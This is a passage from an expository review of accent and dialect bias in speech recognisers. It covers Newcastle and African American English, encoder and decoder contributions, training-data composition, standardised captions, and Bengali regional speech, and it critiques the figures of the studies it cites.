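People in Newcastle, like some Glaswegians, say *yous*. The recogniser Rev AI often transcribed this as *you*, which Serditova and colleagues count as standardisation. At other times it wrote *news* or *I've*, and it turned *if yous* into *few*. It sometimes changed *wor* to *our*, and sometimes wrote *out* or *all* or omitted the word. The wrong words sound similar to the originals, which suggests that the recogniser output the closest-sounding word that it rated as likely.

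The 2025 study searched the recordings of all 160 speakers, not just its sample, for these two pronouns. Recognition of *yous* was poor regardless of the speaker's age or gender. *Wor* was recognised significantly better for speakers aged 21 to 40 than for those aged 16 to 20.

Recognisers can have trouble even with verbs that sound familiar. In African American English, *be* can express a habit, so "he be working" means that he works regularly, whether or not he is working now. If a recogniser transcribes a patient's "my chest be hurting" as "my chest is hurting", it turns a recurring symptom into a current one.

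Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, collected 376 instances of habitual *be* and 2,974 other uses of *be*, as in "be quiet" or "they might be in the house", from interviews with African Americans. They then checked how often two recognisers got the word right:

| Recogniser | Habitual *be* | Other uses of *be* |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Speech | 32.7% | 71.6% |
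| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 8.0% | 39.2% |

Habitual and ordinary *be* sound the same, and the difference in accuracy remained when the researchers allowed for background noise, speaking rate and the amount of surrounding speech. This points to grammar as the cause. In standard English, *be* rarely follows *I* directly, so a recogniser trained mostly on standard English will tend to rate "I'll be in my office" as more likely than "I be in my office". When Google's system processed a speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance, its accuracy rose to 76.9% for ordinary *be* but fell to 28.5% for habitual *be*.

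The systems also made more errors on the words around habitual *be*. Google's error rate for the words before *be* was 55% when it was habitual and 37% otherwise. Both systems are old, and DeepSpeech made many errors even on ordinary *be*, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current products perform.

Speakers of African American English can also leave out *is* and *are* in the present tense, as in "she happy", but only where standard English would allow a contraction such as "she's". In the 2026 study by Mojarad and Tang, a missing *is* or *are* raised an utterance's word error rate more than a reduced consonant cluster did. When an utterance had both, their effects added up. There was no sign that one made the other worse, although a moderate interaction remains possible. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated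 with each feature did not consistently decrease.

Some of those extra errors may be harmless. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, found that recognisers tend to change the grammar of such speech towards the standard. If somebody says "she happy" and the recogniser writes "she is happy", the message is the same, but losing a habitual *be*, which marks something that happens regularly, is usually worse.

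### Whether pronunciation matters most

Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation, "rather than lexical or syntactic factors", remains a primary source of bias, but the Newcastle studies found errors in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. The Pacific Northwest speakers in Scott and colleagues' study all read the same words in the same frame, so they could not differ in vocabulary or grammar. The test can show that pronunciation is enough to produce a gap, but not that it matters more than other factors. The frame also removes the context that would normally help a recogniser choose between *cot* and *caught*, which probably makes pronunciation matter more than it would in conversation.

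The 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues offers better evidence that pronunciation matters. As Mojarad and Tang point out, the gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases. Differences in wording cannot explain that result. But the comparison could include only phrases that both groups had used, which would leave out most sentences with habitual *be*.

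Pronunciation also accounts for the most errors in Newcastle, about 61%, partly because some features occur more often than others. Every word has a vowel, but people say *wor* only when they talk about something of their own. A recogniser can therefore get a rare feature wrong nearly every time and still make few errors on it in total. Martin and Tang instead measured how often the system recognised each use correctly, and found that Google's got two thirds of the habitual *be*'s wrong.

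The categories in the table also overlap. Serditova and Tang class *gan* as grammar because it is a local form of a verb, but it could equally count as vocabulary. When Rev AI transcribed *me own* as *New Orleans*, they counted a grammar error, although the two phrases sound alike. Sorting such cases differently would change the percentages, even though the recogniser's errors would be the same.

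In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested systems that write down sounds instead of words. They still found differences between groups, even when they forgave confusions between similar sounds. However, they used software to work out the "correct" sounds from written transcripts, so a system that accurately wrote *tes'* for a speaker who dropped the *t* in *test* would be penalised. Some of the differences may therefore come from systems transcribing accents correctly.

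Of these studies, only Mojarad and Tang's was designed to compare a sound feature and a grammar feature on the same utterances, and the grammar feature had the larger effect on word error rate. The study tested one feature of each kind and no vowels, so its results don't show whether pronunciation or grammar matters more in general. They are good evidence, though, that grammar matters appreciably for African American English. The relative importance of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary probably also depends on the dialect. Newcastle English, for example, has many everyday words of its own, so there are more opportunities for vocabulary to cause errors.

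### What speakers can adjust

Many people change how they speak when a recogniser fails, including African American users in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021). Individual words are easier to change than vowel shifts. A Newcastle speaker can say *yes* instead of *aye* and *our* instead of *wor*, but to avoid a vowel shift, a speaker would have to notice it and then alter the vowel in every word that contains it.

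The study of Appalachian English offers some indirect evidence that people find it hard to change their vowels for a recogniser. The Tennesseans were reading aloud, and so probably speaking with some care, but the vowel shift still accounted for half of the errors. However, they were not trying to make a machine understand them, and the study has no casual speech to compare with their reading. They may have weakened the shift a little without removing it. A direct test would ask people to repeat sentences that a recogniser had got wrong, and measure whether their vowels changed.

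## What the encoder and the decoder each contribute to the gap

When a recogniser writes *my life* for a Newcastle speaker's *me life*, the encoder may have registered the wrong vowel, or it may have registered the right one and the decoder still produced the more common phrase. Knowing which happened would help developers decide whether they need more recordings of an accent or more text in a dialect.

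### Three designs

The simplest recognisers have an encoder and no language model. One example is Facebook's Wav2Vec2-large, from 2020. Its encoder turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a vector, a list of numbers describing that moment and its surroundings. A final layer converts each vector into probabilities for each letter and for a "blank". The program takes the most probable symbol at each step, merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so *tt-ee-ss-t* becomes *test*. This last step doesn't check that the result is a word.

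OpenAI's Whisper also has a decoder, which generates the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, based on the encoder's vectors and the text so far. OpenAI trained the original Whisper models on about 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, from which the decoder also learned which words tend to follow others.

Many newer recognisers use a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text as the decoder. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes one that IBM built. Its encoder produces 50 vectors for each second of audio. A connecting network called a Q-former condenses every 15 of them into three, so the language model receives ten a second. The system inserts these vectors into a written instruction to transcribe the speech, and the language model then generates the transcript as it would continue any text.

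IBM also scored the same encoder with and without a language model. Adding the language model cut the word error rate from 14.5% to 9.5% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and from 1.7% to 1.4% on clear audiobook recordings. Predicting what people are likely to write evidently helps on average, but Saon and colleagues did not split these results by accent.

### When likely text overrules the sound

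Suppose the Newcastle speaker's vowel in *me life* is a little unclear. In principle, a recogniser should weigh the possible transcripts like this:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the sound fits the words. The second, called the prior, is how likely the words were before anyone spoke. If the vowel fits *me* four times as well as *my*, but the training text contains *my life* 99 times for every *me life*, then *me life* scores 4 × 1 = 4 and *my life* scores 1 × 99 = 99. The recogniser writes *my life* with 96% confidence, although the sound favoured *me*. With a prior from Newcastle conversation, where the two phrases might be equally common, *me life* would score four times as high as *my life*.

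Whisper and its successors do not calculate the two factors separately, but the same trade-off arises. The prior often helps speakers with an accent. If someone says *the tes' results*, the prior makes *test* a much better guess than *Tess*. Removing the language model would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off with 700 synthetic recordings. Each contained an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "lice" in "white lice", where a listener would expect "rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 cases (22%) and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36%). Qwen2-Audio combines Whisper's encoder with a pretrained language model, so its decoder is probably the main reason for the difference, though the two models' training also differed. The sentences were designed to cause such errors,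 which are surely rarer in ordinary speech.

The encoder's vectors, too, apparently contain some expectation of which word fits. Glazer and colleagues took the 153 sentences that Whisper had got wrong and disturbed its internal components by mixing in their response to white noise. Disturbing the encoder recovered the spoken word in 130 cases, and disturbing the decoder did so in 126. If the encoder only passed on the sound, adding noise to it should make the transcript worse. The researchers tried many components, however, so a few of the recoveries may have been luck.

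Encoders can also preserve traces of sounds that seem to be missing. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, looked at African American English speakers who dropped the last consonant of words ending in *nt* or *nd*. They trained a simple classifier to predict the ending from an encoder's vectors for the *n* alone. Its best accuracy was 93.5% with wav2vec2-base and 95% with Whisper-small, compared with about 50% by chance.

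The classifier may have recognised whole words, such as *want*, because the encoders also process the rest of the sentence and the same words appeared in training and testing. Even so, the encoders contained enough information to identify the ending, so the missing consonant does not fully explain why a recogniser gets such a word wrong.

### Black and white speakers reading the same prompts

Pretrained language models learn mostly from standard written English, so speech recognisers built on them might transcribe other varieties less accurately. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, using nine models: Wav2Vec2-large, three versions of Whisper, and five recognisers from Alibaba (Qwen3-ASR), NVIDIA (Canary-Qwen) and IBM (Granite-Speech) that are built on pretrained language models.

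The study used about 43,000 recordings. About 26,500 came from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people from seven ethnic groups in the United States read the same prompts, so differences in wording cannot explain the gaps between groups. The rest came from Common Voice, where about 2,300 recordings had one of six accent labels.

The table gives the word error rates for Black and white speakers in Fair-Speech. The difference and the Black-to-white ratio are recalculated from the paper's figures. The last column is the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among all seven groups, the measure Ginjala and colleagues used.

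| Recogniser | White | Black | Difference | Black-to-white ratio | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 points | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper-medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 | 3.7 |
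| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 points | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven groups in every model, but Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language-model decoders do not widen racial gaps. Their main evidence is that the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's was lower for Granite-8B than for any Whisper model. Wav2Vec2 had an even lower ratio, but they set it aside because it was inaccurate for everyone.

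But for Whisper, the worst-to-best ratio does not compare Black speakers with white speakers. In Whisper-large-v3, it compares Black speakers, who have an error rate of 10.2%, with Asian speakers, at 3.3%. Ranking the models by Black-to-white ratio instead moves Whisper-large-v3 into first place, with the lowest ratio, and drops Granite-8B behind two Whisper models and its own smaller version. Three of the five models with pretrained language models have a higher Black-to-white ratio than any version of Whisper.

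This does not establish that language-model decoders widen the gap, because Whisper's near-parity may have little to do with dialect. Its error rate of 9.4% for white speakers is strangely high, given that Qwen3-1.7B's is 2.8% on the same recordings. Inserted words account for only 0.6 points of Whisper's 9.4%. Whisper-large-v3 also had an error rate of 11.4% on speakers aged 46 to 65, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. Perhaps Whisper makes more errors on some recordings of older white speakers for a reason that the paper doesn't identify.

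Fair-Speech is also a weak test of whether a decoder's prior for standard text harms dialect speakers. That prior does most harm when people use non-standard grammar, such as the habitual *be* of African American English, and scripted prompts leave little room for such grammar. The dataset also labels speakers by ethnicity, not dialect. The results do show a large performance gap tied to pronunciation or recording conditions for several current designs, but they cannot show how language-model decoders handle dialect grammar.

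Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, but also the second-highest Black-to-white ratio, because it improved on older models for both groups but much more for white speakers. Its error rate is about 18% lower than Whisper-large-v3's for Black speakers and 70% lower for white speakers. On this evidence, Qwen3-1.7B is the best of these recognisers for a Black customer, though an auditor could fairly ask Alibaba why the improvement was so uneven.

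### Inserted text on Indian-accented speech

Oddly, the largest Whisper model did worse than the smallest on 511 Indian-accented recordings from Common Voice. The label "Indian" is self-reported and does not separate people who grew up speaking English from those who learned it later.

| Whisper version | Word error rate | Inserted words | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
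| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The large model replaced fewer words with wrong ones than the other models did, but it inserted far more, 495 in all. Text that a recogniser produces without any basis in the audio is often called a hallucination. The large model transcribed a sentence about a police officer named Boyd as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over, and "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Its insertion rate on American accents was only 1.0%, and none of the five models with pretrained language models had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the Indian recordings.

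Ginjala and colleagues advise against using Whisper-large-v3 for accented speech without protection against such insertions. That is sensible, but a small number of recordings may cause most of the spike. The 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate on Indian accents runs from 9% to 44%, as one would expect if a few clips set off very long loops. Without the inserted words, the error rate would be about 9.4%, the lowest of the three versions. A typical Indian-accented speaker may therefore do better with the large model, but with some risk of a ruined transcript.

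Repetition loops seem to start when the decoder stops following the audio. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tended to cause loops in Whisper, and replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a normal recording. Replacing the output of a single layer's cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, stopped 76% of the loops. Replacing the output of the components that process the text written so far had no measurable effect.

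Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, caused similar failures by bypassing the last encoder block in two NVIDIA recognisers, neither of which has a large language model. The one without any language model mostly produced garbled fragments. The other, whose small decoder keeps track of the text so far, repeated itself in 98% of the sampled outputs. Neither invented fluent sentences. This suggests that the failure can begin in the encoder, while the decoder affects whether the user sees garbled or repeated text.

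Recognisers built on pretrained language models can also translate speech unasked, carry out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, or leave out long stretches, as *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes. A low insertion rate would not reveal these omissions.

### Whether audio compression explains accent gaps

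Ginjala and colleagues suggest that how a recogniser compresses audio matters more for accents than the size of its language model. Among three models of roughly similar size, the worst-to-best ratio across the six accents was 1.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as low compression, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen (medium) and 3.3 for Granite-2B (high). This is plausible because a model that squeezes several moments of speech into one vector could lose the small differences that distinguish an unfamiliar accent's vowels.

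The pattern depends heavily on the smallest groups, however. There were only 51 African-accented recordings, 98 Australian and 99 Canadian, and these groups supply the best or worst figure in all three ratios. With the two largest groups, Indian and American, the order disappears:

| Recogniser | Compression, as classed by Ginjala and colleagues | Worst-to-best ratio, six accents | Indian-to-American ratio |
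|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | low | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | medium | 2.0 | 1.23 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | high | 3.3 | 1.24 |

The models' actual compression rates are also close. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the model's encoder produces 12.5 vectors a second. Canary-Qwen's encoder works at the same rate, and Granite's language model receives ten. Whisper's encoder produces 50, according to *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026). It compresses speech the least of these systems, yet Whisper-large-v3 had the highest accent ratio of all nine. The smaller Qwen3 model has the same rate as the larger one but an accent ratio of 2.7.

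Experiments that change only the compression are more informative. *Voxtral* (2025) compares four rates in one model and reports little loss of accuracy as the rate fell from 50 to 12.5 vectors a second. At 6.25, the error rate on French rose by more than a percentage point. *Towards Audio Token Compression in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that reducing the number of vectors sixfold doubled the error rate on audiobooks. Severe compression reduces accuracy, but neither experiment measured accents separately.

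The Q-former is not an obvious cause either. When IBM compared it with a simpler connecting network at the same compression, the Q-former made slightly fewer errors on Common Voice (9.6% against 10.4%). Training data could explain the ranking just as well, since Alibaba trained Qwen3-ASR's encoder on about 40 million hours of speech, hundreds of times as much as IBM used.

### Noise, silence and missing sound

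People often talk to recognisers in a noisy street or on a bad line, so Ginjala and colleagues repeated their tests with damaged audio. They added background noise, added echo, inserted a silence at a random point, or blanked out short chunks. They tested each of these four kinds of damage at three levels, on nine models and two collections, for a total of 216 runs.

Blanking out 30% of the sound reduced the worst-to-best ratio between ethnic groups in every model, but this is hardly an improvement, since even the most robust model, Qwen3-1.7B, then had an error rate of 34%. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words under these conditions, 86% of them in loops, while Qwen3-1.7B inserted 1,353. Whisper's loops could run longer because the researchers let it write up to 440 word-pieces per recording and the language-model recognisers only 256, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

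Moderate noise widened the accent gap in Qwen3-1.7B. Its worst-to-best ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.0, partly because the error rate for the 99 Canadian clips happened to fall. The gap between the larger groups widened less. The error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for American ones, which raised the ratio between them from 1.3 to 1.5. A recogniser with fairly similar error rates for two accents in quiet conditions may therefore have a larger gap in noisy ones.

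Inserting silence had the largest but least consistent effect. A silence a quarter as long as the recording raised Whisper-small's accent ratio from 3.2 to 15, because errors on the 51 African-accented clips roughly quadrupled. With longer silences, the ratio fell almost back to 3.2.

In Whisper-large-v3, adding silence three quarters as long as the recording raised the error rate for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4%, but lowered it for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%. These opposite effects probably arose because silence makes Whisper prone to repetition loops, and with so few recordings, chance partly determines which group the loops affect. Silence is still a real risk for users, because people pause in ordinary conversation.

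### How recognisers represent second-language accents

Recognisers might avoid accent gaps if their encoders gave the same word similar vectors whoever said it. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) examined whether they do, using two versions of Whisper and two NVIDIA models, Parakeet and Canary-1B-v2. They scored each speaker's first language from 0 to 100 for its distance from English. German, for example, is much closer to English than Vietnamese.

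In five of six collections of English speech, error rates tended to rise with this distance. When the researchers combined the collections and adjusted for differences between them, Whisper-small made about 50% more errors on speakers at the far end of the scale than on native speakers. But distance explained anywhere from 1% to 56% of the variation between first languages, depending on the collection and the model. Speakers' proficiency in English probably explains some of the rest.

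The exception was Fair-Speech, where error rates fell as distance increased. Four listeners tried to tell its native speakers from its second-language speakers and were right only 59% of the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the second-language speakers, who all live in the United States, have come to sound more American. Another likely reason, noted by Ginjala and colleagues, is that the collection's native English speakers are disproportionately Black and Native American. An ethnic gap can therefore hide or reverse a second-language gap if a study looks only at first languages.

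To see what happens inside the recognisers, Cheng and colleagues compared each recording's vector at every layer with the average for native speakers:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{C \cdot E}{\lVert C \rVert \, \lVert E \rVert}$$

Here *E* is the recording's vector and *C* is the native average. The result is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases. Speakers whose first language is further from English tended to be further from the native average inside the models, and the separation was clearer in deeper layers. In Whisper and Parakeet, recordings further from the average tended to have more errors.

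Cheng and colleagues conclude that encoders should do more to reduce the differences between accents. Yet Canary-1B-v2 separated accents about as clearly as the other models did, and its separation was less strongly linked to errors. A recogniser can evidently encode a speaker's accent and still get the words right. Accent information might even help the decoder, for example by making it more likely to output *say* when a Newcastle speaker's vowel would otherwise suggest *see*. The study is also correlational, and its six collections differ in recording quality and subject matter, which could push some groups' vectors away from the average for reasons other than accent.

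### Changing one part at a time

Comparing finished recognisers is a weak way to identify which part causes a gap, because they differ in many respects at once. The claim about racial gaps rests on nine models, and only one of them, Wav2Vec2-large, has no language model. It learned to transcribe from only 960 hours of audiobooks, so its poor results are weak evidence about its design. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) reports that a much newer encoder-only model from IBM was only 0.7% less accurate than the top-ranked speech language model. The claim about compression rests on three models. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of training data.

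The comparison between the two Granite models is cleaner because they share an encoder design and differ mainly in the size of the language model. The larger model had lower error rates for both Black and white speakers, but the gap between the two groups was 4.5 percentage points, up from 3.4 with the smaller model. Its error rate on Indian accents was also higher than the smaller model's, at 12.9% against 10.4%, largely because it inserted more words. A larger language model therefore does not guarantee a smaller gap, although this is only one pair of models.

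Another approach is to retrain only one part of a recogniser. *Damage Control During Domain Adaptation for Transducer Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes adapting a recogniser to 11 dialects from Britain and Ireland by adding small trainable modules to either the encoder or the decoder. Changing the decoder helped only a little, which the paper attributes to the dialects differing mainly in sound. That explanation is plausible for recordings of set English sentences, which contain little dialect vocabulary or grammar for a decoder to learn. The result might be different for Newcastle conversation, which includes dialect words such as *wor* and *yous*.

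## How training data sets the default variety

Encoders and decoders both learn from recordings paired with text. Reid and Williams (2023) remark in *Common Voice and Accent Choice* that accent bias in speech technology is usually unintentional. A recogniser can end up working best for one variety because most of its training recordings are in that variety, or because transcribers wrote everything in the standard variety.

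### Training on an average

During training, a program compares the model's output for each recording with the accompanying text and calculates a loss, a number that is higher the less probability the model gave to the right words. It then adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the recordings. If the speakers fall into groups, that average is

$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the training data that comes from group $g$, and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group's recordings.

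Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is the number of errors per hundred words. Speakers of the standard variety supply 95% of the recordings and get 5 errors per hundred words. Newcastle speakers supply the other 5% and get 30. The average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25. Halving the Newcastle speakers' errors would lower the average by 0.75, while cutting the standard speakers' errors from 5 to 4 would lower it by 0.95. If the model cannot do both, training favours the second change, even though the first would help the people it affects far more.

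Conflicts like this arise when the same sound stands for different words. A Newcastle *say* can sound like a Londoner's *see*. If 97 of every 100 training examples of that sound are labelled *see*, the model's most accurate prediction without other clues is always *see*. It will be right 97% of the time and wrong about every Newcastle *say*. In effect, the model learns how most people in the data pronounce each word, and mistakes an unusual pronunciation for a different word.

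However, the rest of the sentence often contains clues to the speaker's accent, and a large model can learn one set of pronunciations for Newcastle and another for London. Improving recognition for one group then doesn't worsen it for the other, and the amount of speech from a group matters more than its share. One per cent of the 680,000 hours used to train the first Whisper models would be 6,800 hours, nearly twice as much as all the English in a recent version of Common Voice. A small share of the training data is therefore not always a handicap, even without a training objective that protects the worst-served group.

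### Who is in the recordings

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 175 audio datasets from papers published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 59 speech papers, 35 relied on LibriVox, a library of old books that volunteers read aloud, or on datasets derived from it. YouTube was the most common source of audio overall, and others included podcasts, TED talks and parliamentary speeches. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages the researchers checked, 50 were entirely in English.

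Much of the training data is careful speech, read aloud or addressed to an audience. Everyday conversation is scarcer, partly because transcribing it takes a lot of work. *Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) examines one conversational collection, Switchboard-2, a set of American phone calls from the late 1990s. Most of the callers were university students, and their average age was about 24.

Mozilla set up Common Voice to collect more diverse voices. Markl also examined its 2021 English release, 2,015 hours of speech from more than 75,000 volunteers. About half the recordings had no accent label, and most of the rest were from people who chose US or England English. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) report that nearly 70% of the labelled English recordings are US English and around 25% are England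 English.

Even a perfectly representative group of volunteers would supply little dialect, because they read prompts aloud, many from Wikipedia. Other volunteers check that each recording matches its prompt, so a recording in which a Glaswegian changed *you* to *yous* should be rejected.

Accent labels also hide a lot of variation. Until mid-2022, Common Voice contributors could only pick an accent from a list. Mozilla then let them use their own words, and Reid and Williams found 148 descriptions that were not on the list. Most were places, but people also described their accents as "educated", "sassy" or "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP is a prestigious British accent). Only six speakers wrote that they had a Southern United States accent. There are surely more Southerners in the collection, but those who picked "United States English" have the same label as Californians who did.

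Some information about speakers gets lost when people reuse recordings. LibriVox has a table of its readers' accents, which Yong and colleagues used to find American readers. LibriSpeech, a popular training set made from LibriVox recordings, has no accent labels, and Reid and Williams found none in TED-LIUM or People's Speech either. None of the nine datasets that Agnew and colleagues examined in depth recorded race or ethnicity.

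Software that guesses a speaker's dialect can partly solve this problem. *Voxlect* (2025) describes a collection of such classifiers. When its developers grouped German and Mandarin recordings by predicted dialect, they saw much the same pattern of recognition errors as with the true labels. But they kept only recordings for which the classifier was more than 70% confident, which may favour strong accents. The method is therefore better suited to finding a gap than to counting how many speakers of each dialect a dataset contains.

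Developers of commercial models often disclose little more than the total hours of training audio, such as the 40 million for Qwen3-ASR's encoder. NVIDIA's Canary models were trained on 85,000 hours, according to *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025). Such totals are a poor predictor of how well a model recognizes accented speech. Roll and Graham tested ten models on second-language speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, and one Canary model had an error rate of 4.0%, slightly below the 4.2% of a large Whisper model trained on about eight times as much data.

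Agnew and colleagues note that most of the datasets behind the largest audio models are closed to outside auditors. Without access to them, researchers may infer from a group's high error rate that the group is rare in the training data. They may well be right, but they cannot then use the inferred rarity as evidence of what caused the errors.

### Standardised captions as training labels

Captioned video gives developers an enormous supply of speech paired with text, but captioners write for viewers, who may find a word-for-word transcript tiring to read. Poncelet and Van hamme (2025), in *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling*, explain that television subtitlers shorten sentences, correct grammar and replace dialect with the standard. If someone from Newcastle says *me own life*, for example, the captioner may write *my own life*.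 A model trained on that caption gets a higher loss for writing *me*, the word the speaker used, than for writing *my*.

This problem is separate from a shortage of data, and more recordings can make it worse. A thousand extra hours of Newcastle speech with standardised captions would help a model handle the accent, but would also train it to write *my* when speakers say *me*. Developers cannot easily avoid such captions, because television has more dialect and second-language speech than most speech datasets.

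Poncelet and Van hamme trained a Flemish speech recogniser on television subtitles. Its performance got worse when they used the subtitles as if they were exact transcripts, but improved when they redesigned the model to learn subtitles and exact transcripts as two separate tasks. The most efficient design had a separate decoder for each task.

Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, looked at how far recognisers standardise dialect. They used children's bedtime stories from Bavarian radio, read by professional speakers in their own regional dialects and transcribed in both dialect and Standard German. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German transcript. Even measured against that transcript, the best Whisper model had a word error rate of 31%, compared with 9% on stories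 told in Standard German.

One speaker says *da Mathilda ihr Geldstück* (literally "the Mathilda her coin"), which in standard German would be *Mathildas Geldstück*. Whisper wrote *der Mathilda ihr Geldstück*, which standardises the first word but keeps the dialect grammar. Whisper standardised 75% of the words that differed from standard German in their sounds or endings, but none of the possessives. Where the dialect used a different word altogether, Whisper usually made an error. Overall, it mostly respelled the dialect in a standard way and only occasionally translated it.

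Standardised captions may be part of the reason, but this study cannot show this. Recognisers without a language-model decoder stayed closer to the dialect spelling, although they too had learned from Standard German text. Blaschke and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the type of decoder. They also tested a version of Whisper given extra training on Swiss German, with a mix of standard and dialect transcripts. It got slightly better at writing Swabian, a related dialect, but worse at nearly all the others.

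Exact transcripts are harder to produce when a dialect has no agreed spelling. The Bavarian dialects have none, so the transcriber had to improvise. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) found serious problems in some languages in three widely used public collections, including Common Voice. One kind of problem was more common in languages with less institutional support. Using Taiwanese Southern Min as their example, they recommend settling questions such as spelling and dialect boundaries before recording starts. These are language policy decisions, and Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, argue that speech technology companies already make such policy through how they train and test recognisers.

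### Too little data, or too far from the standard?

A recogniser may do badly on a group because it was trained on too little of that group's speech. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) maintains that there is "no technical barrier" to a system that works well for any particular accent. But some varieties might be harder to learn because they are further from the standard one, so equal amounts of data might not produce equal results.

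Chan, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*, found signs of both biases when they tested the transcription service Otter on 24 varieties of English, 21 of them spoken by second-language speakers. Otter made fewer errors on the varieties that its maker claims to support. In both supported and unsupported varieties, it made more errors with speakers whose first language is tonal, meaning that pitch distinguishes words, as in Mandarin.

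A companion study, *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes* (Choe, Chen and colleagues, 2022), looked at which sounds Otter got wrong when 1,227 people read the same short passage. Errors on groups of consonants, such as writing *asked* for *ask*, were more common for speakers whose first language doesn't allow such groups. Vowel errors also varied with the speaker's first language. When a Vietnamese speaker said *thick slabs*, Otter wrote "techs lab".

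Tone itself may not be the cause, because Choe and colleagues also class the tonal languages Mandarin, Cantonese, Thai and Vietnamese as languages without consonant groups at the start or end of a syllable. The pattern also appears in systems other than Otter. Roll and Graham found that one of the Canary models had an error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, compared with about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress patterns more like those of English.

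None of this rules out a shortage of data, because nobody outside the companies knows how many hours of each accent the systems were trained on. Otter's maker lists both Chinese and German accents as supported, but the training data could still contain far more German-accented than Chinese-accented speech. The speakers' proficiency in English may also have differed.

For the Bengali collection Ben-10, Dipto, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects*, recorded 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 people in ten regions of Bangladesh. The best existing recogniser, a version of Whisper that already had extra training on standard Bengali, had an average word error rate of 81%, which fell to 70% after further training on the regional recordings.

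| Region | Regional training speech | Test vocabulary missing from a standard Bengali collection | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 4.9 hours | 23% | 49% | 36% |
| Narsingdi | 5.1 hours | 38% | 79% | 64% |
| Rangpur | 4.8 hours | 38% | 83% | 78% |
| Narail | 6.9 hours | 43% | 76% | 62% |
| Barishal | 3.8 hours | 45% | 81% | 67% |
| Kishoreganj | 7.7 hours | 47% | 92% | 86% |
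| Sylhet | 13.6 hours | 50% | 87% | 75% |
| Sandwip | 4.8 hours | 53% | 92% | 82% |
| Habiganj | 4.3 hours | 54% | 79% | 65% |
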